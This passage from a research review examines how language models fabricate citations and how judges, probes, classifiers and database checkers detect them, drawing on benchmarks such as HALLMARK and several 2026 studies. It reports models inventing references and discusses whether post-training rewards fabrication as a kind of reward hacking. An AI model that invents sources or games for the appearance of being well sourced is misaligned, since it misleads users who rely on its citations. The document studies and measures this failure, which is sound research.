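of its fabrications, and it would accept about half of what it invents. The judge is equally discerning in both cases, but the fabrications are much better chosen in the second. A different model trained on similar text would probably find many of the same references convincing.

Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.1 invent some of the references in HALLMARK. GPT-5.1 caught 65.6% of these, compared with 84.6% of altered records. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B also did worse on the invented references, catching 72.2% and 73.0%. GPT-5.1 doesn't seem especially bad at detecting its own inventions, because it flagged them 24 percentage points more often than real papers, compared with gaps of 2 points for DeepSeek and 20 for Qwen.

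This comparison supports the argument less than it appears to. GPT-5.1 missed about 31 of these 90 references, but it missed only about ten among all the wholly invented papers, invented titles and fake DOIs in the same set, so most of the 31 must have had other faults. They were probably real papers with wrong details, which are hard to catch because doing so requires exact recall.

Models can write real references by accident. An audit found that 23 of the 113 references that GPT-5.1 was supposed to have made up were real papers. Across HALLMARK's two main public sets, 52 real papers had been labeled "hallucinated". Kim and colleagues gave these papers to Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and took a majority vote, counting "uncertain" as fabricated. The majority vote was correct for 97.5% of 80 documented fabrications, but it also classed as fabricated about two-thirds of the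 real papers, which resembled fakes.

Results on articles that ChatGPT cited in 2023 suggest that strong models can do better. Sonnet caught 96.1% of the 139 articles that ChatGPT invented outright and wrongly flagged only 5.8% of the real ones. GPT-5.1 caught 96.4% but flagged 28.5% of the real ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught only 34.5% of the invented ones.

But the real articles in that test were ones that ChatGPT had recalled. Algaba and colleagues found that GPT-4 favours highly cited work, so other models could probably recall many of these articles too. Sonnet could have done well by recognising famous papers and rejecting everything else.

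### What the text alone gives away

Fabricated references differ slightly from real ones in their wording and layout. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) collected 69,557 references that ten models had written in four academic fields, and trained classifiers to separate real references from fabricated ones without looking anything up. The classifiers used 27 features of the text, including the length of the title, the number of authors, the year and the presence of a DOI. The best one was right 79.1% of the time, with an AUC of 0.876, whereas calling every reference real would have been right 58.3% of the time. On references from a model it hadn't seen in training, its AUC averaged 0.834 and ranged from 0.672 to 0.916 across models.

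The classifier did well by combining many weak features. The most informative one, the age of the cited work, had an AUC of only 0.619. References that matched a real publication cited somewhat older work (11.7 years against 10.5) and named slightly more authors. They also included "et al." more often than the rest (22% against 5%).

However, the classifier largely learned to tell accurate citations of real papers from inaccurate ones, rather than real papers from invented ones. Naser scored each reference from 0 to 100 on how well it matched a database record, with 60 points for the title and 20 each for the authors and year, and counted anything below 80 as hallucinated. Of the references counted as hallucinated, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79. When Naser had a model with web search check 75 of these, 71 turned out to be real. A missing year or author can also lower the matching score directly,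 so some of the classifier's features partly determined the label it was trained to predict.

Kim and colleagues found much less information in surface features. Their logistic regression, a simple classifier, used eight features and was right 58.8% of the time on HALLMARK, compared with 54.2% for always giving the more common answer. Naser's logistic regression was 65.2% accurate, much worse than the best classifier, so a more flexible classifier might do better on HALLMARK too. But most of HALLMARK's fakes began as real records, so they resemble real ones.

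Because models wrote all of Naser's references, the classifier may have learned patterns that don't apply to references written by people. It could label a person's hasty note of a real book as fabricated because the note has one author and no "et al." The study also doesn't show whether chatbots use any of these features when they judge a reference.

### Prestigious venues

Citing a famous journal might make an invented paper more believable. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, the largest experiment on venue prestige, used invented citations with 480 venues in four tiers of prestige and surnames from different parts of the world. It measured how often models misjudged a cited claim, not whether they believed the source existed, so it can't settle this question.

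Prestige had almost no effect on error rates. The gap between the tiers with the highest and lowest error rates was 0.53 to 3.68 percentage points, depending on the model, and errors did not rise or fall steadily with prestige in any model. Surnames mattered about as little, with gaps of 0.7 to 1.9 points between surnames from different regions in the three models tested on the full set of prompts. Adding a fabricated citation to a true claim had a larger effect, raising the error rate by 3.2 points (DeepSeek V3.2) to 22.3 points (Llama 3.1 8B).

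A model can accept that a paper exists and still reject its supposed finding, or accept a true claim while doubting the paper. In Llama, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, fabricated citations led to more errors on true claims but fewer on false ones, which means these models called claims false more often in both cases. They may have judged the citations to be fake. But real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models, so the presence of any citation may have made the models more likely to call a claim false.

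No study appears to have tested whether changing only a venue's prestige affects models' judgments of whether a document exists. The closest evidence is from Dahl and colleagues, who found that GPT-3.5 accepted fewer invented cases attributed to the Supreme Court than to district courts. This is the opposite of what we would expect if prestige alone made the model more likely to accept a case, but the cases also differed in other ways.

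False rejections of real papers in HALLMARK don't follow prestige either. On average, 18 checkers, some with database access, wrongly rejected 44% of the papers from ICML, 36% from ICLR and 32% from NeurIPS, three of the most prestigious conferences in machine learning, compared with 13% from AAAI and 9% from CVPR. Kim and colleagues attribute this to missing identifiers, since every AAAI and CVPR record had a DOI and none of the others did. GPT-5.1's false rejection rates differed by almost 70 percentage points between conferences.

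But DOIs may not explain the pattern in every model. When Kim and colleagues removed them in the field-by-field test, Gemini 2.5 Flash's false positive rate stayed the same and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose by only 3 points. They didn't run that test on GPT-5.1.

Researchers could test the effect of prestige directly by attaching the same invented title and authors to a leading journal, a little-known real one and a nonexistent one. If models accepted the first version more often than the second, the journal's prestige or familiarity would be making the fake more believable. The difference in acceptance between the second and third versions would show how much the journal's existence matters.

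## What probes of hidden states detect in fabricated citations

Naser's classifier reached an AUC of 0.876 using only features of a reference's text. A model's hidden states could contain more evidence, because they combine that text with any information about the reference that the model learned in training. Researchers have therefore trained probes on hidden states to separate correct citations from fabricated ones. The probes score well, but what they detect is less clear.

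### How a probe works

To train a linear probe, a researcher runs many references through a model, records the hidden state h at a chosen layer, and labels each reference 1 if it is fabricated and 0 if it is real. Logistic regression then finds a weight for each number in h:

estimated probability of fabrication = σ(w·h + b)

The probe scores a reference by computing σ(w·h + b), where w·h multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and σ maps the total to the range from 0 to 1. The researcher then tests the probe on new references. An AUC of 0.9 means that the probe scores a randomly chosen fabricated reference higher than a randomly chosen real one 90% of the time.

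The researcher looks up each reference and labels it real or fabricated, and the probe can use anything in the hidden states that correlates with those labels. Suppose the fabricated references in the training set tend to have later publication years than the real ones. The hidden state at the year token encodes the year, so the probe could score well from the year alone. A high score wouldn't show that the model uses the year when a user asks whether a paper exists, let alone that it has any memory of the paper.

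Researchers can test whether a model uses a signal by steering the model along the probe's direction. They also need to try random changes of the same size, because a large enough disturbance will alter any model's output. Even a successful intervention doesn't show what the signal represents. For example, steering along Ferrando and colleagues' recognition directions changed Gemma's answers, but those directions track familiarity rather than existence.

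### A separate probe for each field

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine models write about 108,000 computer-science references from memory. They checked each field against the scholarly database OpenAlex and used a model with web search to settle doubtful cases. Two experts agreed with 93% of the verdicts in a sample of 200. Author lists were the hardest field. When asked for 15 references at a time, no model got more than 14% of author lists right. Citation style made no measurable difference.

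Chen and colleagues then trained probes on Qwen2.5-32B, the best of the nine models at writing references. They passed each finished reference back through the model, with tags around the title, authors, venue, year and DOI, and trained one probe per field on the hidden states of that field's tokens. They kept all references on the same topic together, in either the training set or the test set. The probes had AUCs of 0.812 to 0.922 when tested on the field they were trained on. When tested on other fields, their AUCs fell to between 0.46 and 0.59, close to chance.

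This is some evidence against a general signal that a document doesn't exist. If no paper has the stated title, the authors and DOI listed with it can't be right either, so a probe that detected such a signal in titles should work at least moderately well on authors. However, surnames and DOI digits are very different tokens, and a probe might not transfer between them even if they shared a signal. The probes transferred noticeably better in Mistral Small 24B, so the separation between fields also depends on the model.

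The labels don't quite measure existence either. A real paper with the wrong authors counts as an author error. The title labels come closer, but the database lookup started from the DOI if there was one. When asked for 15 references, Qwen got 54% of DOIs right but only 40% of titles, which suggests that many references paired a working DOI with a title that didn't match. Some of those titles may belong to real papers but be marked wrong, unless the second check caught them.

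### High scores in the earliest layers

Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers, and the probes already did well in the early ones. The year probe was best at layer 2, with an AUC of 0.830, and got worse in later layers. The author probe's AUC was 0.892 even at its lowest point, layer 8, and rose to 0.935 at layer 46. The title probe peaked at 0.888 in the last layer.

After two layers, a hidden state probably reflects little beyond the token itself and its neighbours. In the older models that Saynova and colleagues studied, exact recall depended on the middle layers. The early scores therefore probably come from wording, such as which year, surname or conference appears in the reference. Chen and colleagues didn't test this inference by comparing their probes with a classifier that sees only the text. The inference fits the year probe well, since Xu and colleagues found that model-written references with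 later dates are more likely to be invented. The author probe's improvement in the middle layers could reflect recall, but it is small compared with the probe's performance at layer 8.

Repeated references may also have raised the probe's accuracy. The 50 topics overlap, and a famous paper such as "Attention Is All You Need" could easily come up under both "vision transformers" and "efficient attention". Even if the training and test sets use different topics, the same paper could appear in both, so a probe could learn in training that its title is correct.

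### Amplifying and silencing neurons

Chen and colleagues next looked for individual neurons behind the errors. For each neuron, they measured how much it contributed to its layer's output while the model read a field. They fitted classifiers designed to use few neurons, repeated this on 20 random subsamples, and kept the neurons that were selected more than 60% of the time and were more active on errors. This left between 30 (for DOIs) and 224 (for titles) of the 1.77 million neurons.

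They multiplied these neurons' activity by four or set it to zero, and had the model write new references. As a control, they set the same number of randomly chosen neurons to zero. The table shows how often the model got each field right when they changed that field's neurons.

| Field | No change | Activity × 4 | Activity set to zero | Random neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 4.7% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
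| Authors | 17.5% | 8.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 27.7% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 31.6% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 38.1% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

Amplifying the neurons lowered accuracy in every field, most of all for titles. But the control experiment only silenced random neurons, so we don't know how much amplifying random neurons would lower accuracy. The DOI neurons provide the best evidence of a specific effect. Amplifying them lowered accuracy for DOIs but raised it in the other four fields, which general damage to the model wouldn't explain.

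The evidence from silencing the title neurons is less convincing. Silencing them raised title accuracy by 6.5 percentage points over the unchanged model, but each condition asked for only 100 references, so the gain could be due to chance. Accuracy was 22.9 points higher than when random neurons were silenced, mostly because silencing random neurons lowered accuracy by 16 points, a surprisingly large drop for so few neurons. Across the five fields, the advantage over random silencing fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.062).

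The experiment therefore shows that some of these neurons affect how a model writes references. Chen and colleagues didn't ask the model whether any reference was real, so the neurons may play no part in how it judges whether a reference exists.

### Obscure works and works that don't exist

A probe could also score well by detecting difficult questions, since models invent more when they can't recall an answer. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to rule this out in a study with hypotheses and analyses registered in advance. The 900 questions cover US federal case law, medicine and other academic fields, and come in three equally common types:

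- Known-real questions ask for well-indexed works.
- Obscure-but-real questions ask for works with between 2 and 49 citations.
- Unanswerable questions ask for works that don't exist, which Naboulsi confirmed by searching four databases for similar titles.

A model is unlikely to recall the requested work for either of the last two types of question, but only the obscure questions have a real answer.

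Naboulsi first tested whether a general truth probe works on citations. The probe was trained on 4,026 true and false statements and separated other statements of this kind with an AUC of 0.947. On 4,587 citations written by the model Tülu-3-8B, its AUC was 0.434, within the range of probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. No other layer gave an AUC above 0.528. Naboulsi had stated in advance that such a result would show only that the probe doesn't transfer, since the hidden states could still contain information about fabrication in another form.

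A second probe, trained on half of the citations and tested on citations from different questions, had an AUC of 0.886. Naboulsi compared this probe with one trained to predict each question's difficulty from the same hidden states.

| Signal used to detect fabrication | All test citations | Obscure and unanswerable questions only |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication probe | 0.886 | 0.895 |
| Difficulty probe | 0.522 | 0.530 |
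| Difficulty score alone, without hidden states | 0.504 | 0.572 |

The fabrication probe therefore isn't just memorising questions, and it doesn't depend on difficulty as Naboulsi measured it. But that measure was crude, because it was based on whether the base model cited anything in four answers to the question. The base model cited nothing in 79% of its answers, probably often because it ignored the request, so the score may be a poor measure of how hard a question was.

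The study also leaves out a more important confound, the model's familiarity with the cited work. Tülu generated all these citations from memory, so the real ones are mostly works it had memorized, which the invented ones can't be. Limiting the test to hard questions doesn't fix this, because a model that can't recall an obscure paper can cite a famous one instead.

Familiarity alone could produce an AUC this high. Suppose a model finds 80% of the real works familiar and 10% of the invented ones. A detector that outputs only "familiar" or "unfamiliar" would have an AUC of (0.8 + 0.9) ÷ 2 = 0.85. Among unfamiliar works, its AUC would be 0.5, so it couldn't tell real works from invented ones.

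Other cues could have helped the probe too. Naboulsi split the data by question, not by cited work, so the same case or paper could appear in both halves. The hidden states also reflect the prompt, and some prompts produced far more fabrications than others. The labels may be biased towards familiar works. Naboulsi checked 60 citations that an automated judge had called fabricated and found that 12 were mislabelled. If those 12 were mostly obscure works, a probe that detects familiarity would have been marked correct for repeating the judge's mistakes.

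Naboulsi used a compressed copy of an 8-billion-parameter model because there was no money left to run the planned 70-billion-parameter model. Naboulsi claims only that a signal correlated with fabrication can be read from the hidden states, and explicitly does not claim that the model knows a citation is fake.

The rest of the study measures how often models fabricate citations. In nine post-trained models, asking for at least two citations raised the share of answers with a fabricated citation from 34% to 74%, while asking for a longer answer raised it only to about 45%. Post-training also increased fabrication overall. On the obscure questions, the rate rose from 4.8% in base models, which seldom cite anything, to 56.7% in the final versions. Naboulsi had predicted a steeper rise on obscure questions than on others, which would have suggested that training rewards answers for looking well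 sourced, but the rise was no steeper. Simple instruction-following could explain the results equally well.

### Surnames that predict birthplaces

Even a probe that works well on ordinary errors may fail when familiar parts fit together plausibly. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested this with invented people, so they could control exactly what a model had learned. They generated 20,000 profiles, each with a full name and six attributes, such as birth city, university and employer. Each person received the attribute value assigned to their surname with probability ρ and a random value otherwise, so a higher ρ tied surnames to attributes more strongly.

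For someone the model has never met, the chance that the surname's usual value is right is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

where k is the number of possible values. With 100 cities, say, this is 1% when ρ is 0 and about 90% when ρ is 0.9. In the first case, the model can be confident only about people it has memorised, so its confidence reveals whether it met a person in training. In the second, it can be confident about anyone with a familiar surname.

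Wang and colleagues trained small language models on 10,000 of these people. They then changed some of the people's middle names to create new people whose names were otherwise familiar. They asked the models where each person was born and tried to identify the answers about new people from the model's confidence or with a linear probe of its hidden states. Some methods worked well when ρ was 0, but they got much worse as it rose, and most did poorly at 0.9. Detection also got worse as ρ rose when the researchers taught the profiles to SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing model. Training models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people became less effective too. Making the models larger, from 100 million to 1 billion parameters, didn't help.

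These new people closely resemble the chimeric references that İlter found, because a surname can predict a birthplace much as an author's name can predict a topic or journal. If a model expects Karpathy to write about deep learning, an invented deep-learning title under his name might produce none of the uncertainty that a detector relies on.

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this problem. They prove that, in a simplified family of regression models, a model that generalises well will be confident wherever the correlation holds, even about cases absent from its training data. A model that only memorises its training examples avoids this false confidence but can't generalise at all. Language models have to generalise, so some false confidence may be hard to avoid.

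The pattern also appeared in existing models answering real questions. Wang and colleagues measured how often the people and things in a question appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as those in the model's answer. More overlap went with higher confidence, more consistent answers, and errors that were harder to detect. In GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, most detectors, including linear probes, were barely better than chance in the group with the most overlap.

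One example question was which academic society the computer scientist Sarita Adve was elected to in 2020. The model named the Association for Computing Machinery, which appears alongside "computer scientist" far more often than the right answer, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. This part of the study is observational, so questions with more overlap may have differed in other ways. None of the experiments involved asking whether a document exists.

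### Do hidden states add anything to the text?

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) comes closest to testing existence itself. Li, Ma and Wang gave two models descriptions of software weaknesses and hacking techniques and asked for their identifiers in two public catalogues. An identifier is real only if it appears in the catalogue, so there is no dispute about whether it exists.

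A probe of Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states detected answers containing fabricated identifiers with an AUC of 0.944, but a classifier given only the identifiers scored 0.983. Li and colleagues combined this classifier with others based on the text, the prompt and the model's confidence, and reached 0.9889. Adding the hidden states raised the AUC to 0.9905. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding them raised it by 0.004.

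Li and colleagues also turned each identifier into a statement that it exists in the catalogue and had Qwen read it, which is closer to an existence judgement. The probe's AUC rose to 0.978, but its contribution beyond the other information was still only 0.0043. About 93% of the statements in each test also appeared word for word in the training set, so a probe or text classifier could succeed by learning which identifiers are real. They couldn't estimate from these data how well either would do on new identifiers.

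These results support a broader criticism of probing. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that, when models answer freely, ten features of the visible text match or beat probes of hidden states. It also finds that unreliable labels can make it look as if there is an internal signal, which is a concern for any study that checks citations automatically. Kazei found that hidden states improved predictions of whether an answer was correct by about three percentage points or less over features of the prompt. He points out that correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, which a model need not represent. Whether a document exists also depends on the world, so a model need not represent that either.

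In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (October 2026) addressed this question directly with 12 models. They averaged the hidden states separately for correct and incorrect answers to 50 questions, then used the difference between the two averages to choose between answers to new questions. For every model on each of three multiple-choice knowledge tests, this method scored lower than the model's own answers, by 3.4 to 26.0 points.

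On a fourth test, TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, the hidden states did better than the output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. But a direction based on the answers without the questions was almost as accurate, so most of the advantage seems to come from the answer text. The TruthfulQA direction was also nearly unrelated to the directions from the other tests. Naboulsi's general truth probe was trained partly on TruthfulQA, which may help explain why it didn't work on citations.

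Other studies found cases where hidden states contain information missing from the output. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) used hidden states and a few dozen labelled examples to estimate economic statistics. These estimates were often more accurate than the model's written answers, especially for less common statistics. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) recovered knowledge that models were concealing. Steering the models along the recognition direction changed their answers, while steering along a matched control direction did not, so the models were using that information.

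These findings are compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' result, because a model may use most of what it has stored on an easy multiple-choice test and much less when it has to recall a rare number. Judging whether an obscure paper exists is more like recalling a rare number. Calderon and colleagues found that models fail to recall many facts they have stored, so a probe might find traces of a real paper that the model would reject. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) offers some support for this. Its probe separated questions Llama 3.1 8B could answer from ones it couldn't with an AUC of 0.953, compared with at most 0.60 for popularity alone. But the probe measures what the model can answer, and a paper can exist without the model having any information about it.

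Probes also tend to detect only the kind of error they were trained on. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues found that probes trained on errors constructed by researchers generally failed on errors that models made naturally. A probe trained on altered records like those in HALLMARK might therefore miss citations that a chatbot invents. Naboulsi, as well as Chen and colleagues, avoided this problem by using models' own fabrications, but their probes might fail on references that a user pastes in from elsewhere.

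### Separating existence from familiarity

Nobody has yet shown that a probe detects whether a document exists and not just whether it is familiar. Brzezinka's probes separated famous Polish athletes from obscure real ones almost perfectly, so a probe that seems to detect existence may be detecting familiarity. A convincing test for documents would have to control for this.

One way is to take two equally obscure real papers on the same narrow subject and swap their authors. This gives four references:

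| | Authors of paper A | Authors of paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Title of paper A | Real | Invented |
| Title of paper B | Invented | Real |

Swapping the author lists of two real papers produces two invented references, so each title and each author list appears once in a real reference and once in an invented one. The probe then has to use the combination of title and authors, because a familiar name or an unusual title appears equally often in both kinds of reference. The references should omit the venue, year and DOI, or the two papers should share a venue and year, so that these details don't show which references are real. None of the papers used to train the probe should appear in the test.

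The tester should then repeat the experiment with papers published after the model's training data ends. These weren't in the training data, so a probe should score about 0.5, and a higher score would mean that some clue remains in the wording. If the probe scored 0.75 on older papers and 0.5 on the new ones, it would be detecting a memory of the particular paper. Such a memory would be useful evidence that a paper is real, but its absence wouldn't show that the paper is fake.

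Well-known fakes such as *Varghese* would make a good additional test. The name appears often in news coverage and court documents, so a newer model may represent it as familiar, and a probe that detects only familiarity would classify the case as real.

The last step is to steer the model along the probe's direction while asking it whether each reference is real, and to compare the results with steering by the same amount in random directions. If only the probe's direction changed the model's answers, the model would be using the information the probe detects to judge existence.

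## When a failed search is taken as proof of fabrication

A database record can show that a paper exists even when a model has no memory of it, so a model with access to search should not have to rely on familiarity. But when a search finds nothing, models often assume that nobody wrote the paper, even though the index may just not cover it.

Kim and colleagues allowed two models up to five lookups for each reference in HALLMARK. GPT-5.1 could search databases including Crossref, OpenAlex and the preprint server arXiv. In a separate setup, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could each call bibtex-updater, the researchers' own program, which searches several databases and compares the details. The Sonnet figures come from the first of its two runs.

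| Model and tools | Fabrications flagged | Real papers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, no lookups | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.1, database search | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5.1, bibtex-updater | 98.0% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no lookups | 78.1% | 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, bibtex-updater | 99.0% | 43.1% |

With lookups, GPT-5.1 rejected slightly more of the real papers than it had from memory, and Sonnet rejected 3.4 times as many. The lookups should have confirmed that most of these papers exist, because Kim and colleagues had included each one only after finding its title in at least two databases.

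The lookups helped the models tell real papers from fabricated ones. GPT-5.1's sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.2 to 1.9 with database search, and Sonnet's from 1.9 to 2.5 with bibtex-updater. But both models also shifted strongly towards calling papers fabricated. Sonnet's criterion went from −0.18, a slight bias towards "real", to 1.08, a strong bias towards "fabricated".

On its own, bibtex-updater wrongly flagged only 5.1% of the real papers, so the models were rejecting many papers that the tool hadn't flagged. When Kim and colleagues ran the tool on every reference and put its output in GPT-5.1's prompt, the model wrongly flagged 14.4% of the real papers, and 25.6% of those in a second set of references.

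### A real paper missing from one of three indexes

Kim and colleagues trace the false rejections to how the models combined results from different databases. A model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match, even though the databases cover different works.

A Crossref search could easily miss a real paper from the 2022 NeurIPS conference, because Crossref holds records of works that publishers register with it, and HALLMARK's NeurIPS records have no DOIs. OpenAlex, which also covers works without a Crossref DOI, would find the paper, and so would arXiv if a preprint was posted there. A model that stops searching when Crossref finds nothing would call the paper fabricated.

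Bayes' rule gives a very different answer. Suppose that each index holds 90% of real papers like this one, and returns an accidental match for 1% of invented ones. Each match then multiplies the odds that the paper is real by 0.9 ÷ 0.01 = 90, and the miss multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.1. If the indexes are independent, the combined result is

90 × 90 × 0.1 ≈ 800

so a model that began with even odds should end at about 800 to one that the paper is real.

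Kim and colleagues searched Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv for every reference and applied three fixed combining rules to the same results, to test the effect of the rule alone. They counted a match if a database returned a title at least 85% similar to the cited one.

| Flag the reference if | Fabrications flagged | Real papers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| any database has no match | 83.5% | 72.9% |
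| at least two have no match | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| all three have no match | 25.1% | 4.9% |

Of the real papers, 52.8% were missing from exactly one database (the first row minus the second), compared with 41.8% of the fabrications, so a single miss was not evidence of fabrication here. Absence from all three databases was about five times as common among the fabrications as among the real papers.

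The models didn't follow the first rule strictly, since GPT-5.1 with database search wrongly flagged 47.8% of real papers, while the rule itself flagged 72.9%. But the experiment shows that changing the rule can remove most false rejections without changing the databases.

### Absence everywhere, or a contradiction

The strictest rule misses three-quarters of the fabrications because it searches only for titles. Many of HALLMARK's fabrications have a real title with the wrong authors or venue, so the search finds a match. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend flagging a reference if it is missing from every source or if a matching record contradicts its details. They would send a reference missing from only one source to a human reviewer.

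Kim and colleagues' own tool, bibtex-updater, works similarly. It flagged 82.0% of the fabrications and gave no verdict on about 14% of all references because it couldn't find a record to support one. They then built a two-stage cascade, in which a language model with up to five lookups checks only the references the tool can't settle. They counted any reference still unsettled as fabricated. With Sonnet as the second stage, the cascade flagged 99.0% of the fabrications and 3.7% of the real papers. With GPT-5.1, it flagged 97.4% of the fabrications and 3.9% of the real papers. On the second set of references, each version wrongly flagged 5.8% of the real papers.

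The language model contributed less to these results than it appears. The tool settled 882 of the 1,119 references and passed the other 237 to Sonnet, which called 151 fabricated and 2 real. It left 84 undecided, and the scoring counted those as fabricated too. Flagging all 237 as fabricated without Sonnet would have given almost the same result. This would have worked only because more than nine in ten of them were fabricated. In an ordinary bibliography, many of the references without a record would be real but obscure works.

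Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside HALLMARK, and the benchmark's tests partly mirror the tool's checks, so they treat the cascade's results as an upper bound. However, the tool accepted 40 of the 52 real papers that HALLMARK had mislabelled as fabricated, so it wasn't simply reproducing the benchmark's labels.

The tool did much worse outside machine learning. It gave a verdict on only 29% of 152 real biomedical papers from 2021 to 2023. It wrongly flagged 17, or 11.2% of the total and more than a third of those with a verdict. The second stage, Sonnet, helped here by clearing all but about a dozen of the roughly 108 papers the tool had left undecided. The cascade's overall false positive rate was 18.9%.

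Mismatched details can also mislead a checker. In an earlier version of the biomedical test, the references gave authors' initials instead of full names, and some gave the year of online publication instead of the print year. The tool treated these differences as contradictions and wrongly flagged 37.5% of the real papers.

### New papers and failed lookups

A paper's absence from every index is also weak evidence of fabrication when the paper is new. Kim and colleagues report that Semantic Scholar, Crossref and OpenAlex take weeks to months to add new arXiv preprints. arXiv lists preprints immediately, but not the versions that conferences later publish. When a model does not recall a new paper, failing to find it adds little reason for doubt, because both failures result from the paper's age.

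Sometimes a search fails because the database rejects the request. Semantic Scholar rejected Kim and colleagues' access key during their tests, and OpenAlex has required a key since early 2026. If a program records a rejected request as "no match", a real paper becomes suspect. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five citation checkers and found similar weaknesses, including limited database coverage, incomplete records and inconsistent results.

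Researchers can make the same mistake when they label citations to score checkers. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for citation checkers, defines a citation as hallucinated if no authoritative source matches all its essential details. Under that definition, a real paper that no source lists counts as hallucinated, and a checker that rejects it is scored as correct. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), an audit of computational linguistics papers, counts a citation as fake if a manual search finds no such paper, or finds a similar one but at least two key details match no reliable source.

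*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, has a stricter rule. Repeated manual searches must fail, and the auditors must also show that details in the reference are fabricated. This helps keep obscure real works from being labelled fabricated, but a fabricated reference could pass if nobody can disprove its details.

Zhao and colleagues found matches in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex for 95.1% of their 111 million references, which left more than five million unmatched. They removed entries that weren't academic references and searched Google Scholar for the rest. They then estimated fabrication only from the rise in unmatched references since late 2022, without labelling individual references.

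### How 17% became 0.14%

In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models led to no identifiable work. In November he replaced that version with the audit that found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%, in the same 50 papers.

Most of the original error came from extracting references from PDF files, and little came from gaps in the indexes. When the extraction dropped the space after a DOI, the program joined the DOI to the text that followed, looked up the combined string and found nothing. Of 154 citations that İlter had classed as broken links, 116 had extra text attached in this way. The program also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers.

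For the new audit, İlter read the references from the authors' source files and compared them with the 939 citations he had called "phantoms". He matched 731 of the citations to actual references, and his software confirmed 652 of those as real works. The 208 he couldn't match appear to have been fragments of tables, captions and broken lines. None of the 939 was a fabricated reference, and nine of the 13 references that were fabricated were in papers from which the first version had extracted nothing.

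The new audit separates references that a completed search didn't find from references that the software couldn't check. Even so, failing to find a work was a poor guide to whether it was fabricated. The first automated pass flagged 49 references as possible fabrications, either because no search found the work or because the identifier led to a different one. Only five of these were fabricated. The software had classed the other eight fabrications as partial matches because their titles were similar to those of real works. İlter also found 19 real works that were missing from every index he searched automatically, which is more than the 13 fabrications in the whole collection.

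The 0.14% figure is itself uncertain because İlter reviewed the doubtful references with help from Claude, and no second person checked his verdicts. But he left only four references unresolved, and counting them all as fabricated would raise the rate to just 0.19%.

### Gaps in a record of replacements

In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested how models respond when a record has gaps. They studied whether a cited document is still in force, not whether it exists, so the results apply to existence judgements only by analogy.

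Shah and colleagues used RFCs, the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force sets out technical standards. The publisher's index records when a new RFC replaces an old one. For each of 48 replacements, they wrote an answer that cited the old RFC as if it were current, and asked four models to check it. The models saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both RFCs, except for any sentence in the abstracts that mentioned the replacement. When the prompt also included a line from the correct record, every model caught at least 47 of the 48 errors.

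Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the record. The table shows how many of the 24 affected errors each model caught, depending on what the prompt included besides the texts.

| Model | No record | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
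| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Every model did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, and usually passed the faulty answer without comment. The models also did worse when the record read "no replacement recorded", which was true. A second random set of deletions gave a similar result. Trusting the record was reasonable, because nothing in the prompt suggested that it had gaps, and it made the models more accurate on other questions.

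The warning returned three of the four models to about the level they had reached without a record, but they also made their old mistakes again. Shah and colleagues had included 48 correct answers that each cited an RFC updated, but not replaced, by a newer one. From the texts alone, GPT-5.5 wrongly called eight of these RFCs out of date. With the record it made none of these mistakes, and with the warning it made eight again. Gemini went from six to none and back to six. The models seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, without weighing one against the other.

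Here a missing entry led the models to accept a bad citation, whereas in HALLMARK a missing database record led them to reject good ones. In both cases, the models treated the missing information as conclusive. A warning that an index is incomplete might therefore lead models to reject fewer real papers. But if they responded as they did to the RFC warning, they would go back to judging references by familiarity and the other cues they use without search.

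### Fakes that search confirms

Search can also falsely confirm a reference. Two of the fabricated references that İlter found, including the distorted citation of Self-Refine, carry the correct arXiv number of a real paper, so looking up the number seems to confirm them. Comparing author lists should expose such references, but İlter's automated comparison flagged only two of the nine chimeric ones. For five of the others, the altered title no longer led to the real work. He had to read the entries to identify them. In HALLMARK, a checker that tested only whether a reference's DOI worked also missed most fabrications, catching 21.8%.

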